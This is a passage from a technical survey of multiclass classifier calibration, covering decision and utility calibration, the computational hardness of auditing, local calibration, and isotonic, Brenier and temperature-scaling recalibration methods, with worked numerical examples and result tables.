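The rule divides the simplex into A regions, one for each action. Expected losses are weighted sums of probabilities, so the borders between regions are flat. With two actions, a single border separates two halfspaces. The decision calibration error is the largest value of this sum over all such divisions.

For the six orderings, the error is 0.047 with two actions and 0.094 with three. With four, it is 0.141, the full L2 error. The six predictions form a hexagon, and the direction of the error alternates from corner to corner. Two actions divide the hexagon with one straight cut, and all but one of the errors on each side cancel. With four actions, one can cut off the three corners that share a direction, so no errors cancel.

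### How much data and computation this takes

A flat cut has only about K adjustable numbers, so it can't fit the noise in many more than K labels. Zhao and colleagues use this to prove that n examples are enough to estimate the decision calibration error to within about A^(3/2)·K/√n, ignoring constants and logarithms. For two actions and an accuracy of 0.1, the formula gives 80,000 examples with ten classes and 8 million with 100. By comparison, the smoothness formula gave 3 × 10⁵¹ examples for detecting an L2 error of 0.1 with 100 classes.

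To recalibrate f, they find the division with the largest error, shift all the predictions in each region by the average residual there, and repeat. About A/ε² rounds bring the error down to ε, and apart from a small sampling error, the squared loss does not increase. Searching directly over flat borders is difficult, so in practice they make the borders gradual and use gradient descent.

They tested this on HAM10000, a set of skin lesion images in seven classes, using a network with about 90 per cent accuracy. For a realistic choice between treating and not treating, the actual loss was generally much greater than the loss computed from the predictions, but the two nearly matched after recalibration. With 500 random loss functions and three actions, the average and largest gaps between actual and computed loss both shrank within about five rounds of recalibration, and accuracy rose by 0.4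 percentage points. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and 40,000 calibration images, the gaps shrank less and there was more overfitting. This is unsurprising, because the bound would require 800 million examples for an accuracy of 0.1 with two actions.

Searching for a violation is an obstacle in addition to the number of examples. Gopalan and colleagues study this search, which they call auditing. An auditor receives labelled examples from a classifier whose calibration error, for some class of test functions, exceeds α. It must return a function whose average product with the residual is at least β, where β may be much smaller than α. Each such function allows a correction that lowers the squared loss by an amount of order β²/K. The squared loss never exceeds 4, so the number of corrections is at most of order K/β².

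They prove that auditing is essentially equivalent to agnostic learning, a standard problem in learning theory. In agnostic learning, each example is a point labeled +1 or −1, and the task is to find a function that correlates with the labels if some function in a given class does. "Agnostic" means that no function in the class has to fit the labels perfectly.

A learning problem with points x on the simplex and labels z of 1 or −1 can be turned into an auditing problem. The prediction is the average of x and the corners for classes 1 and 2. Moving z/3 of probability from class 2 to class 1 gives the true frequencies, from which the class is drawn. For x = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) and z = 1, the prediction is (0.40, 0.43, 0.17) and the true frequencies are (0.73, 0.10, 0.17). If z = −1, the probability moves the other way. The true frequency of class 1 therefore differs from its prediction by z/3,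 so any function that detects this miscalibration also predicts z.

Conversely, a learning algorithm can serve as an auditor. For each example, the auditor tosses a coin. On heads, it keeps the real label and marks it +1. On tails, it draws a label from the predicted distribution and marks it −1. Then, for each class separately, it learns to predict the mark from the prediction. If f is calibrated, it can't do better than chance, because real and artificial labels have the same distribution at every prediction. Running the learner directly on each class's residual would also work, but it could require detecting correlations K times smaller.

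Auditing decision calibration for two actions requires learning halfspaces. Daniely proved that this is hard even when some halfspace fits the labels almost perfectly, assuming that no fast algorithm can distinguish random XOR constraints, each of which fixes the parity of a few variables, from constraints that are nearly all satisfiable at once. Under the same assumption, Gopalan and colleagues prove that no auditor for decision calibration runs in time polynomial in K, even if the error is close to 1/3 and β may shrink like any fixed power of 1/K.

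The gradient search of Zhao and colleagues may still work well on real classifiers, since the theorem concerns the worst case. But failing to find a violation this way is only weak evidence that none exists.

*Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the number of examples needed must depend on K. It considers losses that are weighted sums of m features of the outcome, where m equals K when each of the K classes can have an arbitrary loss. If decision makers always choose the action with the lowest predicted loss, any test needs at least about √m examples. If they instead choose each action with probability proportional to exp(−b · predicted loss), the number needed depends only on the number of actions and the tolerance. For example, with b = 10 and two actions with predicted losses of 0.30 and 0.32, they choose the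 first 55 per cent of the time. The method still assumes that one can solve the optimisation problem in each auditing step.

### Smooth functions of one weighted sum

Gopalan and colleagues also replace the sharp threshold with a smooth function. In projected smooth calibration, the test function for class k has the form

wₖ(p) = φₖ(aₖ · p),

where aₖ is a vector of K weights between −1 and 1, and φₖ has values between −1 and 1 and a slope of at most 1. Each test function thus depends on the prediction only through one weighted sum. Full smooth calibration, which requires exponentially many examples, allows any smooth function of the whole vector.

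This form covers every question of the kind "is the label in T?", where T is a set of classes. Give weight 1 to the classes in T and 0 to the others, so that the weighted sum is the predicted probability of T, written p_T. Use the same φ for every class in T and zero for the rest. The product of test function and residual is then

φ(p_T) · (1(Y is in T) − p_T),

which is the product that appears in the two-class smooth calibration error. A small projected error therefore bounds the smooth error for all 2ᴷ sets at once. By the two-class theory, p_T must then be close to the output of some calibrated predictor for T.

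In the four-class example where only merging classes 1 and 2 reveals the miscalibration, the smooth error for T = {1, 2} is 0.02, although the probability of T is off by 0.2 everywhere. This is because the direction of the error reverses between predictions of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and a function with slope 1 can change by only 0.2 between neighbouring predictions. The projected error is 0.08, because it can use all four classes and weights of −1 as well as 1. The L1 error is 0.4. A tolerance that is strict for the L1 error may therefore be too loose for the smooth and projected errors.

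The auditing algorithm doesn't search over weights or functions φ. It relies on the fact that a polynomial of degree about 1/α approximates any φ to within α/4, and replacing φ by the polynomial changes the average product by at most α/2. A polynomial in a weighted sum of probabilities is also a polynomial in the probabilities themselves. The kernel

k(p, q) = 1 + (p · q) + (p · q)² + … + (p · q)ᵈ

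covers all such polynomials up to degree d without listing their terms, of which there can be about Kᵈ. For each class, the algorithm places a copy of the kernel at every example, multiplies it by that class's residual, adds them up, and rescales the sum. This is the construction that gave the best test function for the kernel calibration error.

The drawback is that some of the polynomials have very large coefficients, and the number of examples needed grows with the square of their size. Both the number of examples and the running time are K^(O(1/α)), which is polynomial in K for any fixed α but has a large exponent. If the constant hidden in the exponent were 1, detecting the error of 0.08 in the four-class example would take 4^12.5, or about 34 million, examples. With 1,000 classes, it would take about 3 × 10³⁷. If only sets of at most m classes matter, m replaces K as the base of the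 large power, and the number of examples is otherwise proportional to K.

Under a similar assumption about XOR constraints, Gopalan and colleagues prove that no auditor can run in time polynomial in both K and 1/α. The exponent of K must grow almost as fast as log(1/α), or faster. This leaves a wide gap between log(1/α) and 1/α, which are 4.6 and 100 for α = 0.01. Restricting φ to sigmoids of fixed steepness lowers the exponent to order log(1/α), but a small error then no longer implies that p_T is close to a calibrated predictor.

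When the projected error is small, each p_T is close to a calibrated predictor, but the predictors for different T need not be sums of entries from the same probability vector. In the fixed-label population, for example, a label is chosen at random for each of a million predictions and always comes with that prediction. If the predictions are grouped by p_T for a given T, rounded to the nearest hundredth, a typical group contains thousands of unrelated labels. T therefore occurs in the group about as often as predicted, and a slight adjustment makes p_T calibrated. But with 22 classes the full smooth error is at least 0.02, so any fully calibrated classifier is at an average L1 distance of at least 0.005 from f. Someone who asks only whether an image shows an animal doesn't need a single calibrated classifier that works for every T, but the guarantee is weaker for someone whose decision depends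 on several such probabilities together.

### Utilities chosen in advance

Auditing is hard because the auditor has to search for the worst cut or weighted sum. If the user can say in advance what matters, there is much less to search. Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2025), in *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration*, describe a user by a utility u between −1 and 1, which depends on the prediction and the label. The prediction implies an expected utility v, and the utility calibration error is

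sup over intervals I of | E[ (u − v) · 1(v is in I) ] |.

Because v is a single number, the error of the estimate is of order 1/√n regardless of the number of classes K. The computation is fast once the examples are sorted by v.

For the bet on class 1 against class 2, v takes the values −0.5, −0.3, −0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 across the six orderings, and the average utility is off by 0.2 at each value. The errors at 0.2 and 0.3 have the same sign, so the interval that contains both gives a utility calibration error of 0.4/6, or 0.067.

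A small error means the user can trust v as an estimate, but it doesn't guarantee that the user's decisions are the best possible. Hegazy and colleagues prove that if the user acts whenever v exceeds a threshold, correcting v with any nondecreasing function would lower the expected loss by at most twice the utility calibration error. The restriction to nondecreasing functions matters because, according to *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, which considers all proper losses, estimating the possible improvement is information-theoretically hard if one allows every correction with a slope of at most 1.

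One can also require a small error for every utility in a class. For a fixed accuracy, about K examples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to estimate the errors of all linear utilities at once, where a linear utility has a fixed payoff for each class. The same holds for utilities that depend only on the rank f gives the true class. Finding the utility with the largest error can still be computationally hard, so Hegazy and colleagues draw utilities at random and plot the distribution of their errors.

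They applied this to a vision transformer, a type of image classifier, on ImageNet. The last column of the table gives the largest error over 2,000 utilities: one for each class, and one for each k that indicates whether the true class is among the k most likely.

| Method | Brier score | Top-class ECE | Largest utility error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.225 | 0.095 | 0.124 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.216 | 0.021 | 0.045 |
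| Vector scaling | 0.227 | 0.035 | 0.037 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.228 | 0.032 | 0.054 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.213 | 0.014 | 0.026 |
| Patching | 0.216 | 0.011 | 0.022 |

Patching repeatedly finds the utility and interval with the largest error and corrects the predictions there, so the last column measures the error that patching was designed to reduce. Dirichlet calibration, which fits a linear map to the log-probabilities, has nearly as low a utility error as patching and a better Brier score. Vector scaling and isotonic regression reduced the utility error but made the Brier score slightly worse.

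With 1,500 random utilities of each type, vector scaling was the best recalibration method for rank-based utilities and the worst for linear ones. The random linear utilities assign unrelated values to the 1,000 classes, but a real user would probably value similar classes similarly. The ranking of methods could therefore differ for a question such as "is it an animal?".

Errors can also cancel inside a single utility. Futami, Huang and Takeuchi (2026), in *Hierarchical Utility Calibration for Structured Multiclass Decisions*, study this for classes arranged in a tree. Suppose f gives each of four classes a probability of 0.25, and the utility is 1 for class 1 and 0 otherwise. Classes 1 and 2 together actually have frequency 0.625 instead of 0.5, and class 1 makes up 40 per cent of those cases instead of half. Class 1 then has frequency 0.25, as predicted, so the utility error is zero. The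 first branch of the tree, which separates classes 1 and 2 from the other two, contributes +0.0625 to that error, and the second, which separates class 1 from class 2, contributes −0.0625. Futami and colleagues measure each branch's contribution before adding them up, and their recalibration method changes only the branches with large errors. The cancelled errors don't matter to someone who uses only the final utility, but they do matter to a doctor who makes one decision based on the disease group and another based on the disease.

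### Counting only large bins

Bairaktari and Nguyen keep the whole prediction vector but give little weight to rare predictions. They round predictions down to a grid, as described in the section on bins. For each bin and class, they multiply the bin's share of the inputs, its mass, by the gap between the average prediction and the true frequency. The ℓp error combines these products:

( Σ (mass · gap)^p )^(1/p), summed over bins and classes.

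Here p is an exponent, not a prediction. With p = 1 this is the L1 version of the ECE, and with p = ∞ it is the largest single product. The table gives the error of a classifier whose predictions are always 0.1 too high for one class and 0.1 too low for another, and fall equally often into each of a given number of bins.

| Bins | p = 1 | p = 1.1 | p = 2 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.058 | 0.017 |
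| 100 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.014 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.081 | 0.0014 | 0.00001 |

For any p above 1, spreading the same miscalibration over more bins makes the error smaller. This is what saves data, because a bin can matter only if its mass is large, and there can't be many such bins. Bairaktari and Nguyen give an algorithm that works as follows:

1. Estimate the mass of every bin and keep those above a cutoff. Round the predictions in all other bins to a nearby valid vector and leave them alone.
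2. Find a bin and a class for which mass times gap is too large, and replace the predicted probability of that class with its observed frequency.
3. Move the resulting vector to the nearest point of the simplex.
4. If the new vector falls into the same grid cell as that of another group of bins, merge the two groups and use the prediction of the larger one.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no product is too large.

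For example, if a bin predicts (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and class 1 has frequency 0.4, step 2 gives (0.4, 0.3, 0.1), which sums to 0.8. Step 3 adds 0.067 to each entry. The prediction for class 1 is then still slightly too high and the other two predictions have changed, so the bin may need further corrections. But each correction lowers the squared loss by at least a fixed amount, so the process ends.

The choice of which bins to correct depends on earlier estimates, and the obvious remedy would be fresh data for every step. Bairaktari and Nguyen avoid this by using the fact that groups merge but never split, which lets them reuse the same examples at only a logarithmic cost. For an error of ε, the algorithm needs about

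( 2^(1/(p−1)) / ε^(p/(p−1)) )²

examples, up to constants and logarithms, and K appears only inside a logarithm. For ε = 0.1 this is 100 examples with p = ∞, 40,000 with p = 2 and 10²⁸ with p = 1.1. The number is polynomial in 1/ε for every fixed p above 1, but close to p = 1 it is as hopeless as the bounds for full calibration.

They defend the measure because they think a calibration error should be testable. If a definition takes the largest gap in any bin, a bin that almost never occurs can determine the result, and no realistic sample would reveal it. Weighting each bin's gap by the bin's probability mass prevents this. They also improve on an earlier algorithm for p = ∞, which built a predictor from scratch and needed on the order of K/ε⁴ examples, up to logarithms. Their algorithm starts from a given classifier and increases its squared loss by at most a small amount. A dependence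 of 1/ε² on ε is nearly the best possible, since even distinguishing a frequency of 1/2 from 1/2 + ε takes on the order of 1/ε² examples.

But the weighting can also make easily detected errors look small. With p = ∞, no product can exceed the mass of its bin. A classifier whose predictions are spread evenly over 1,000 bins therefore has an error of at most 0.001, even if its top predicted class is never correct. The top-class check would detect this failure with a handful of examples.

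An accurate network can pass in the same way. ResNet-50 gives a probability above 0.9 to 92 per cent of its CIFAR-10 predictions. These have a mass of roughly 0.09 for each of the ten classes, and the remaining predictions have a total mass of 0.08. No bin reaches a mass of 0.1, so at that tolerance the network would pass whatever its labels were. A tolerance of 0.01 requires about 10,000 examples by the same formula, but it would still miss the most convincing error that Gupta and Ramdas found in this network. The confident predictions of class 4 are off by about 0.05 and have a mass of 0.08, so even if they all fell into one bin, the product of error and mass would be 0.004.

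## Recalibration from nearby predictions and from their order

A recalibration map g with no fixed formula needs a rule for which labelled examples should influence the correction of a prediction. One rule uses the examples whose predictions are nearby. Another uses all the examples but requires g to preserve the order of the predictions.

### Equal frequencies or equal errors

Methods that pool nearby predictions assume either that these predictions have about the same label frequencies, so that r(p) is nearly constant, or that they have about the same calibration error, so that p − r(p) is nearly constant. *Assuming Locally Equal Calibration Errors for Non-Parametric Multiclass Calibration* (Valk and Kull, 2023) was the first paper to state these assumptions explicitly.

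Suppose f returns (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for a new input. The neighbouring predictions in the calibration set average (0.6, 0.25, 0.15), and their labels average (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Under the first assumption, the corrected prediction is the average label, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Under the second, we subtract the neighbours' average error, (0.1, −0.05, −0.05), from the new prediction and get (0.6, 0.25, 0.15). This equals the neighbours' average prediction only by coincidence.

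The first correction uses the new prediction only to find its neighbours, while the second also keeps the difference between the new prediction and those neighbours. If f were already calibrated, the neighbours' labels would average about (0.6, 0.25, 0.15). The first correction would then lower a correct 0.7 to 0.6, and the second would leave it unchanged.

Both corrections use the same labels, so they are equally noisy and differ only in their systematic errors. Suppose that near the new prediction, the true frequency of class 1 rises by b for each unit increase in its predicted probability. If the new prediction is 0.1 above its neighbours' average, the first correction is off by 0.1·b and the second by 0.1·|1 − b|, so the second is better when b is greater than 1/2. For a two-class classifier whose log odds are twice as large as they should be, b is 0.5 at a prediction of 0.5 and about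 1 at 0.9, where the second correction is almost exact. The first is better if the differences between nearby predictions are mostly meaningless, because b is then close to zero. With more classes, neighbours are further away, so the choice matters more.

Histogram binning and kernel-weighted estimates of r use the first assumption. Zhao and colleagues' repair for decision calibration uses the second assumption, shifting all the predictions in a region by their average residual.

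Shifting a prediction by its neighbours' average error and replacing it with their average label can both fail near the edge of the simplex. Suppose f returns (0.97, 0.02, 0.01), and the neighbours' predictions are on average 0.03 too high for class 2 and 0.03 too low for class 1. The shifted prediction is (1.00, −0.01, 0.01), which isn't a probability vector. Setting the negative entry to zero and rescaling gives a valid vector, but the assumption that f has the same error here as at the neighbours is still false, since f can't overestimate a class by 0.03 when it gives that class only 0.02. Average labels always form a valid vector, but they contain too many zeros. If a class has frequency 0.01, there is a 60 per cent chance that none of 50 neighbours belongs to it. The corrected probability is then zero, and the log loss is infinite if the class occurs. These cases are not rare, because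 accurate networks make most of their predictions near the corners.

Valk and Kull's method, based on the second assumption, had a lower ECE than the best earlier methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. *Calibration of Multi-Class Probabilistic Classifiers* (Valk, 2022) had proposed three methods based on the same assumption, using a random forest, nearest neighbours and a kernel respectively. They worked well on datasets with fewer classes and in some cases beat the strongest competitors. Valk defines ECE only for the top class and for single classes, so a lower ECE is only indirect evidence that the whole probability vector is better calibrated.

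### Neighbours among the inputs

Calibration depends only on the average outcome among inputs that get the same prediction, and those inputs can be very different. Suppose f returns (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for two equally common kinds of image. The true frequencies are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for one kind and (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) for the other. These average to the prediction, so f is fully calibrated, although the L1 distance between the prediction and the true frequencies is 0.4 for each kind. This loss is part of the refinement error, so no map g can remove it, but a method that also uses the input can.

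Such methods usually compare inputs by their representation, the list of numbers that a neural network computes in one of its inner layers. *Local Calibration* uses representations to define a local calibration error (LCE) for the top class. It first sorts examples into 15 bins by their top-class probability. For an input x, it then takes the examples in the same bin and averages the difference between each one's top-class probability and its correctness (1 if the prediction was right, 0 if it was wrong). A kernel gives more weight in this average to examples whose representation is close to that of x. The LCE is the absolute value of the average. As the kernel goes from very wide to very narrow, the LCE changes from the bin's ordinary calibration error to the error of a single prediction against its own label.

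A bin can have a small ordinary calibration error but a much larger average LCE. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the best-calibrated bin had an ordinary error of only 0.0061 but an average LCE of 0.0411. *Local Calibration* concludes that the overconfident and underconfident predictions form separate clusters. Noise may explain some of the difference, because it can only raise the average of an absolute value. If about half the predictions in the bin were right and each average rested on the equivalent of 100 neighbours, noise alone would give an LCE of about 0.04. The theoretical guarantee doesn't rule out noise, because it requires about d/(α⁴ε²) examples, where d is the dimension of the representation, ε the accuracy and α the smallest average kernel weight around any input. With 15 bins, α can't exceed 1/15 for a kernel whose maximum is 1. For d = 3 and ε = 0.1, the guarantee therefore requires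 at least 15 million examples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The matching recalibration method replaces the top-class probability of x with the weighted share of correct predictions in the same neighbourhood. This relies on the first of Valk and Kull's assumptions, but applied to inputs instead of predictions. According to *Local Calibration*, the method lowers the calibration error within sensitive groups, such as racial groups, without using data on group membership. It also helps a system decide when to take a safe action, such as asking a human expert.

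In *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance*, Barbera, Perini and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to the whole probability vector. They call f locally calibrated if each prediction is within a tolerance ε of the kernel-weighted class frequencies around its input. They want to correct what they call proximity bias, the tendency of predictions to be badly calibrated where similar inputs are rare.

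They prove that, with enough data and a suitably narrowing kernel, local calibration keeps one version of the full calibration error at or below ε. That version compares f(x) with the class frequencies at the input x, so an error of zero would make f the ideal classifier P(Y | X), a much stronger condition than calibration. If the kernel's width is fixed, local calibration does not always imply full calibration. For example, suppose class 1 has frequency 0.9 in a small cluster of inputs and 0.5 around it. The kernel-weighted frequency inside the cluster might be 0.7, and a classifier that returns 0.7 there is locally calibrated but underconfident.

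LoCal Nets trains a network that turns the original representation into a smaller one and also returns new class probabilities. A penalty based on the Jensen–Shannon distance pulls these probabilities towards the local class frequencies. This distance is the square root of the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of two probability vectors from their midpoint. Between the prediction (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the label average (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), it is 0.15. The distance stays finite when one vector contains zeros, as local frequencies often do. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, LoCal Nets lowered the average LCE by about 36 per cent and the largest by about 64 per cent, though these measures are close to what the penalty reduces. On the usual global measures, the method was competitive with other recalibration methods.

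Representations often have thousands of dimensions, so searching for neighbours among them also suffers from the curse of dimensionality. *Local Calibration* mostly reduces each image's representation from 2,048 dimensions to 2, 3 or 50. *Divide et Calibra* (Barbera, Perini and colleagues, 2026) argues that this reduction loses information, and that a single global correction wrongly assumes errors are alike everywhere. It instead uses vector quantization, which divides the representation space into regions by assigning each point to one of a finite set of code vectors.

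Local label frequencies work better as a supplement to the network's probabilities than as a replacement for them. Wang, Yu and Ming (2026), in *Residual Calibration via Local Feature-Space Refinement*, simulated a two-class problem with 100-dimensional inputs, 2,000 calibration examples and known true probabilities. Where the true probability was between 0.35 and 0.65, the label frequency among the 50 nearest neighbours had an average error of 0.097, compared with 0.107 for the network's own probability. Over all test inputs, the network's average error was lower, at 0.094 compared with 0.106 for the neighbour frequency. With 50 labels and a true probability near one half, sampling noise alone gives an average error of about 0.055, so it could account for more than half of the 0.097.

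Their method therefore returns a weighted average of an already recalibrated prediction and the local frequencies. If the local frequencies get a weight of 0.3, a recalibrated prediction of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and local frequencies of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) give (0.64, 0.23, 0.13). For each new input, the method chooses the weight and the number of neighbours based on how well they would have predicted the labels of nearby calibration examples. With n = 10,000, it considers between 10 and 50 neighbours.

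### Isotonic regression for two classes

Using neighbourhoods requires choosing a width. If f ranks inputs sensibly, we can use their order instead. For two classes, isotonic regression fits the nondecreasing function g closest to the labels in squared distance. Suppose six calibration examples, sorted by their predicted probability of class 1, have the labels 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. The second and third labels are in the wrong order, so the algorithm replaces both with their average, 0.5. This is still above the fourth label, so the algorithm averages the second, third and fourth labels. The result is 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1, 1, which is nondecreasing. On sorted data, this takes time proportional to n.

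The same fit also minimises every proper score, including log loss. Its calibration error on the calibration set is zero because each output is the average label of its flat stretch.

Berta, Bach and Jordan (2023), in *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression*, prove that isotonic regression doesn't reduce the classifier's ability to separate the classes in the calibration data. The ROC curve shows, for every possible threshold, how many positives a classifier identifies correctly and how many negatives it mislabels as positive. After isotonic regression, the curve is the convex hull of the original one, so the area under it stays the same or grows. The first and last stretches often have outputs of exactly 0 and 1, as in the example, so Berta and colleagues move the averages slightly away from these extremes to avoid an infinite log loss.

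### One curve per class

The traditional extension to K classes fits one such curve per class, treating that class as positive and all others as negative, and then divides each of the K results by their sum. Lucena (2018) notes in *Spline-Based Probability Calibration* that this method assumes the correction for a class does not depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the others. The classifier that returns the six orderings of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 violates this assumption. Each of its classes is already calibrated on its own, so the curves change nothing and the L1 error stays at 0.2.

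Dividing by the sum can also undo the curves' corrections, as Gupta and Ramdas found with histogram binning. In the next example, f returns each of two predictions half the time, and there is enough data to fit each curve exactly.

| | First prediction | Second prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) |
| True frequencies | (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) |
| After three isotonic fits | (0.6, 0.5, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.1, 0.1) |
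| After dividing by the sum | (0.500, 0.417, 0.083) | (0.750, 0.125, 0.125) |

After the three fits, every class is calibrated on its own, but the vectors' entries sum to 1.2 and 0.8. The division leaves no class calibrated, but the vectors' average L1 distance from the true frequencies falls from 0.2 to 0.15.

The approach can work well when each class has plenty of examples. Lucena used smooth curves instead of isotonic ones, fitted them to 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, and normalised the results. This reduced a convolutional network's log loss from 0.436 to 0.363 and slightly raised its accuracy.

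### Normalising during the fit

Arad and Rosset (2025), in *Improving Multi-Class Calibration through Normalization-Aware Isotonic Techniques*, include the division in the fit. They use a single nondecreasing function h for all classes, and the corrected probability of class k is

gₖ(p) = h(pₖ) / Σ h(pⱼ), summed over all classes j.

They choose h to minimise the log loss of these normalised probabilities. Monotonicity here means that, within one prediction, a class with a higher probability than another never ends up with a lower one. The problem is no longer convex, so they start from the ordinary isotonic solution and improve it by simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts steps that increase the loss. Each step takes time proportional to n, and calibration with 12,500 ImageNet images took about 15 minutes.

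Their second method sorts the probabilities and adds them up from the largest. For (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the top class has 0.7 and the top two have 0.9. The method estimates how often the true class is among the top m, using a function of m and the total that must not decrease when either increases. If the function returns 0.6 for the first total and 0.85 for the second, the differences give the corrected prediction (0.6, 0.25, 0.15). In the worst case, fitting takes time proportional to n²K⁴, so doubling the number of classes multiplies the time by 16. Fitting took about one second for five classes and two hours for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

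The table shows their results for a DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-100, with temperature scaling for comparison.

| Method | Log loss | Top-class ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.056 | 21.0% |
| One isotonic curve per class | 1.718 | 8.0% |
| One shared curve, normalised afterwards | 1.194 | 7.6% |
| One shared curve, normalised during the fit | 1.112 | 4.9% |
| Sorted totals | 1.204 | 1.6% |
| Temperature scaling | 1.190 | 5.1% |

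Most of the gain in log loss over separate curves comes from sharing one curve. Like the merged problems of Patel and colleagues, this avoids the shortage of positives in each class. Normalising during the fit gives a further, smaller gain. The sorted totals have by far the lowest top-class error but not the best log loss. Arad and Rosset attribute the worse log loss to probabilities near zero, which arise when two successive totals get almost the same corrected value.

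In tests of 75 classifiers on seven image and text datasets, the shared curve with normalisation had the best average rank for log loss on five of the datasets. On ImageNet, it had the lowest log loss for all eight networks. It was most clearly outperformed on Yelp reviews, which have five classes and 12,500 calibration examples. A linear map with separate parameters for each class did better there, presumably because there was enough data to learn how the classes differ.

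Neither of Arad and Rosset's methods can learn such differences, because both treat all classes alike. They would also leave the six-orderings classifier unchanged, because its entries of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 are all correct when averaged over the classes.

### Splitting the simplex in order

Berta and colleagues instead generalise the ROC curve. A threshold for K classes is a point c, which assigns each prediction p to the class k with the largest pₖ − cₖ. With c = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the prediction (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) goes to class 1 and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) to class 2. Berta and colleagues call a recalibration map ROC monotone if every way that a threshold can divide the examples after recalibration was also possible before it. For two classes, an increasing function has this property.

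Their algorithm starts with the whole simplex as one bin:

1. Try many points c in each bin, and divide the bin into K parts with each of them.
2. Discard the splits that would break ROC monotonicity.
3. Make the split whose parts have the most different label frequencies, giving more weight to larger parts.
4. Stop when no permitted split remains.

Each bin returns a slightly smoothed average of its labels. With two classes, this reproduces isotonic regression. In practice, Berta and colleagues check monotonicity only at the thresholds already used for splitting, because the full condition would allow no splits.

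In tests on a logistic regression for three and four classes of the forest-cover data, recursive splitting without the order condition kept lowering the log loss on the calibration set long after it had begun to rise on the test set. With the condition, splitting stopped at about the point where the test loss was lowest, so no one had to choose the number of bins.

The method is practical only for a few classes because its grid of candidate points grows rapidly with K. Bao, Eshraghi and Wang (2026) reimplemented the algorithm with ten steps per dimension in *Brenier Isotonic Regression*. Their version took 0.3 seconds on a dataset with three classes and 54 minutes on one with ten classes and 1,484 examples.

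### Brenier isotonic regression

Bao and colleagues use a condition called cyclic monotonicity. For two predictions p and q, it requires

(p − q) · (g(p) − g(q)) ≥ 0,

so when a prediction moves in some direction, its corrected version must not move backwards along that direction. The full condition extends this to longer lists of predictions. Add up the dot products of each prediction with its own output. Passing the outputs around the list in a cycle must never increase the total. The functions that satisfy this are the gradients of convex functions, and in one dimension they are the nondecreasing functions.

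The condition allows the correction of one class to depend on the others and to differ between classes. In the six-orderings example, the true r satisfies it. For the predictions (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), the true frequencies are (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) and (0, 0.7, 0.3), and the inner product of the differences is 0.12. The longer cycles also satisfy the condition. With enough data, a cyclically monotone fit could therefore remove an error that neither separate curves nor Arad and Rosset's methods can remove.

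Checking every cycle would take far too long, but optimal transport, which here means moving one set of points onto another with the smallest total squared distance, always gives a cyclically monotone result. Bao and colleagues use it to assign the calibration predictions in equal shares to a small number of output vectors, such as 15. They then move the outputs closer to the labels of the predictions assigned to them, and repeat both steps. The final assignment divides the simplex into flat-bordered regions, each with one output. They use few outputs because with as many outputs as examples, each assignment takes time of order n³. The running time does not grow exponentially with K. With 15 outputs, it was 4 seconds for the three-class dataset and 28 seconds for the ten-class one.

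They compared the methods on six small datasets with three to six classes. The table gives the binned L1 error and the accuracy for a linear support vector machine on three of those datasets.

| Method | Balance scale (3 classes): error | Accuracy | Vehicle (4 classes): error | Accuracy | Glass (6 classes): error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.110 | 0.872 | 0.553 | 0.765 | 0.831 | 0.605 |
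| One isotonic curve per class | 0.268 | 0.872 | 0.456 | 0.765 | 0.649 | 0.651 |
| Recursive splitting | 0.012 | 0.456 | 0.009 | 0.259 | 0.044 | 0.349 |
| Brenier, 15 outputs | 0.088 | 0.928 | 0.308 | 0.749 | 0.647 | 0.577 |

Recursive splitting has by far the lowest error, but its accuracy on the vehicle data is about the same as guessing among four classes. It apparently made the classifier nearly equivalent to the constant predictor, which may be due to the coarse grid. This didn't happen when the base classifier was a neural network: recursive splitting then changed the accuracy by at most about three percentage points, and its errors were similar to those of the Brenier method, lower on some datasets and higher on others.

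The error measure also favours both of these methods. The glass test set has only 43 examples, and the bins use 15 intervals for each class, so most distinct predictions are alone in their bin and add noise. A method with 15 possible outputs puts several examples in the same bin, which lowers the noise even if calibration is no better. Bao and colleagues saw this effect when they varied the number of outputs for the neural network on the balance-scale data. The calibration error kept falling as the number of outputs became very small, which they attribute to averaging over the simplex rather than to real calibration. But the log loss was lowest at an intermediate number of outputs.

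## Recalibration with few parameters and the CalArena benchmark

A recalibration map can also have a fixed formula, so that the calibration data only have to determine its parameters. Guo, Pleiss, Sun and Weinberger introduced three such formulas for neural networks in 2017. Write zₖ = log pₖ for the logarithm of class k's predicted probability. Each method computes a score for every class from these logarithms, takes the exponential, and divides by the sum over all classes. The score for class k is

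- zₖ / T in temperature scaling,
- aₖzₖ + bₖ in vector scaling,
- Wₖ₁z₁ + Wₖ₂z₂ + … + WₖₖzK + bₖ in matrix scaling, where the sum runs over all K classes.

Temperature scaling has one parameter, a positive number T shared by all classes. Vector scaling has 2K parameters and matrix scaling has K(K+1). All three methods fit their parameters by minimising log loss on the n calibration examples. The table shows the effect of each method on the prediction (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Parameters not listed there have the values that leave a prediction unchanged.

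| Method | Example setting | Corrected prediction | Parameters, K = 10 | Parameters, K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
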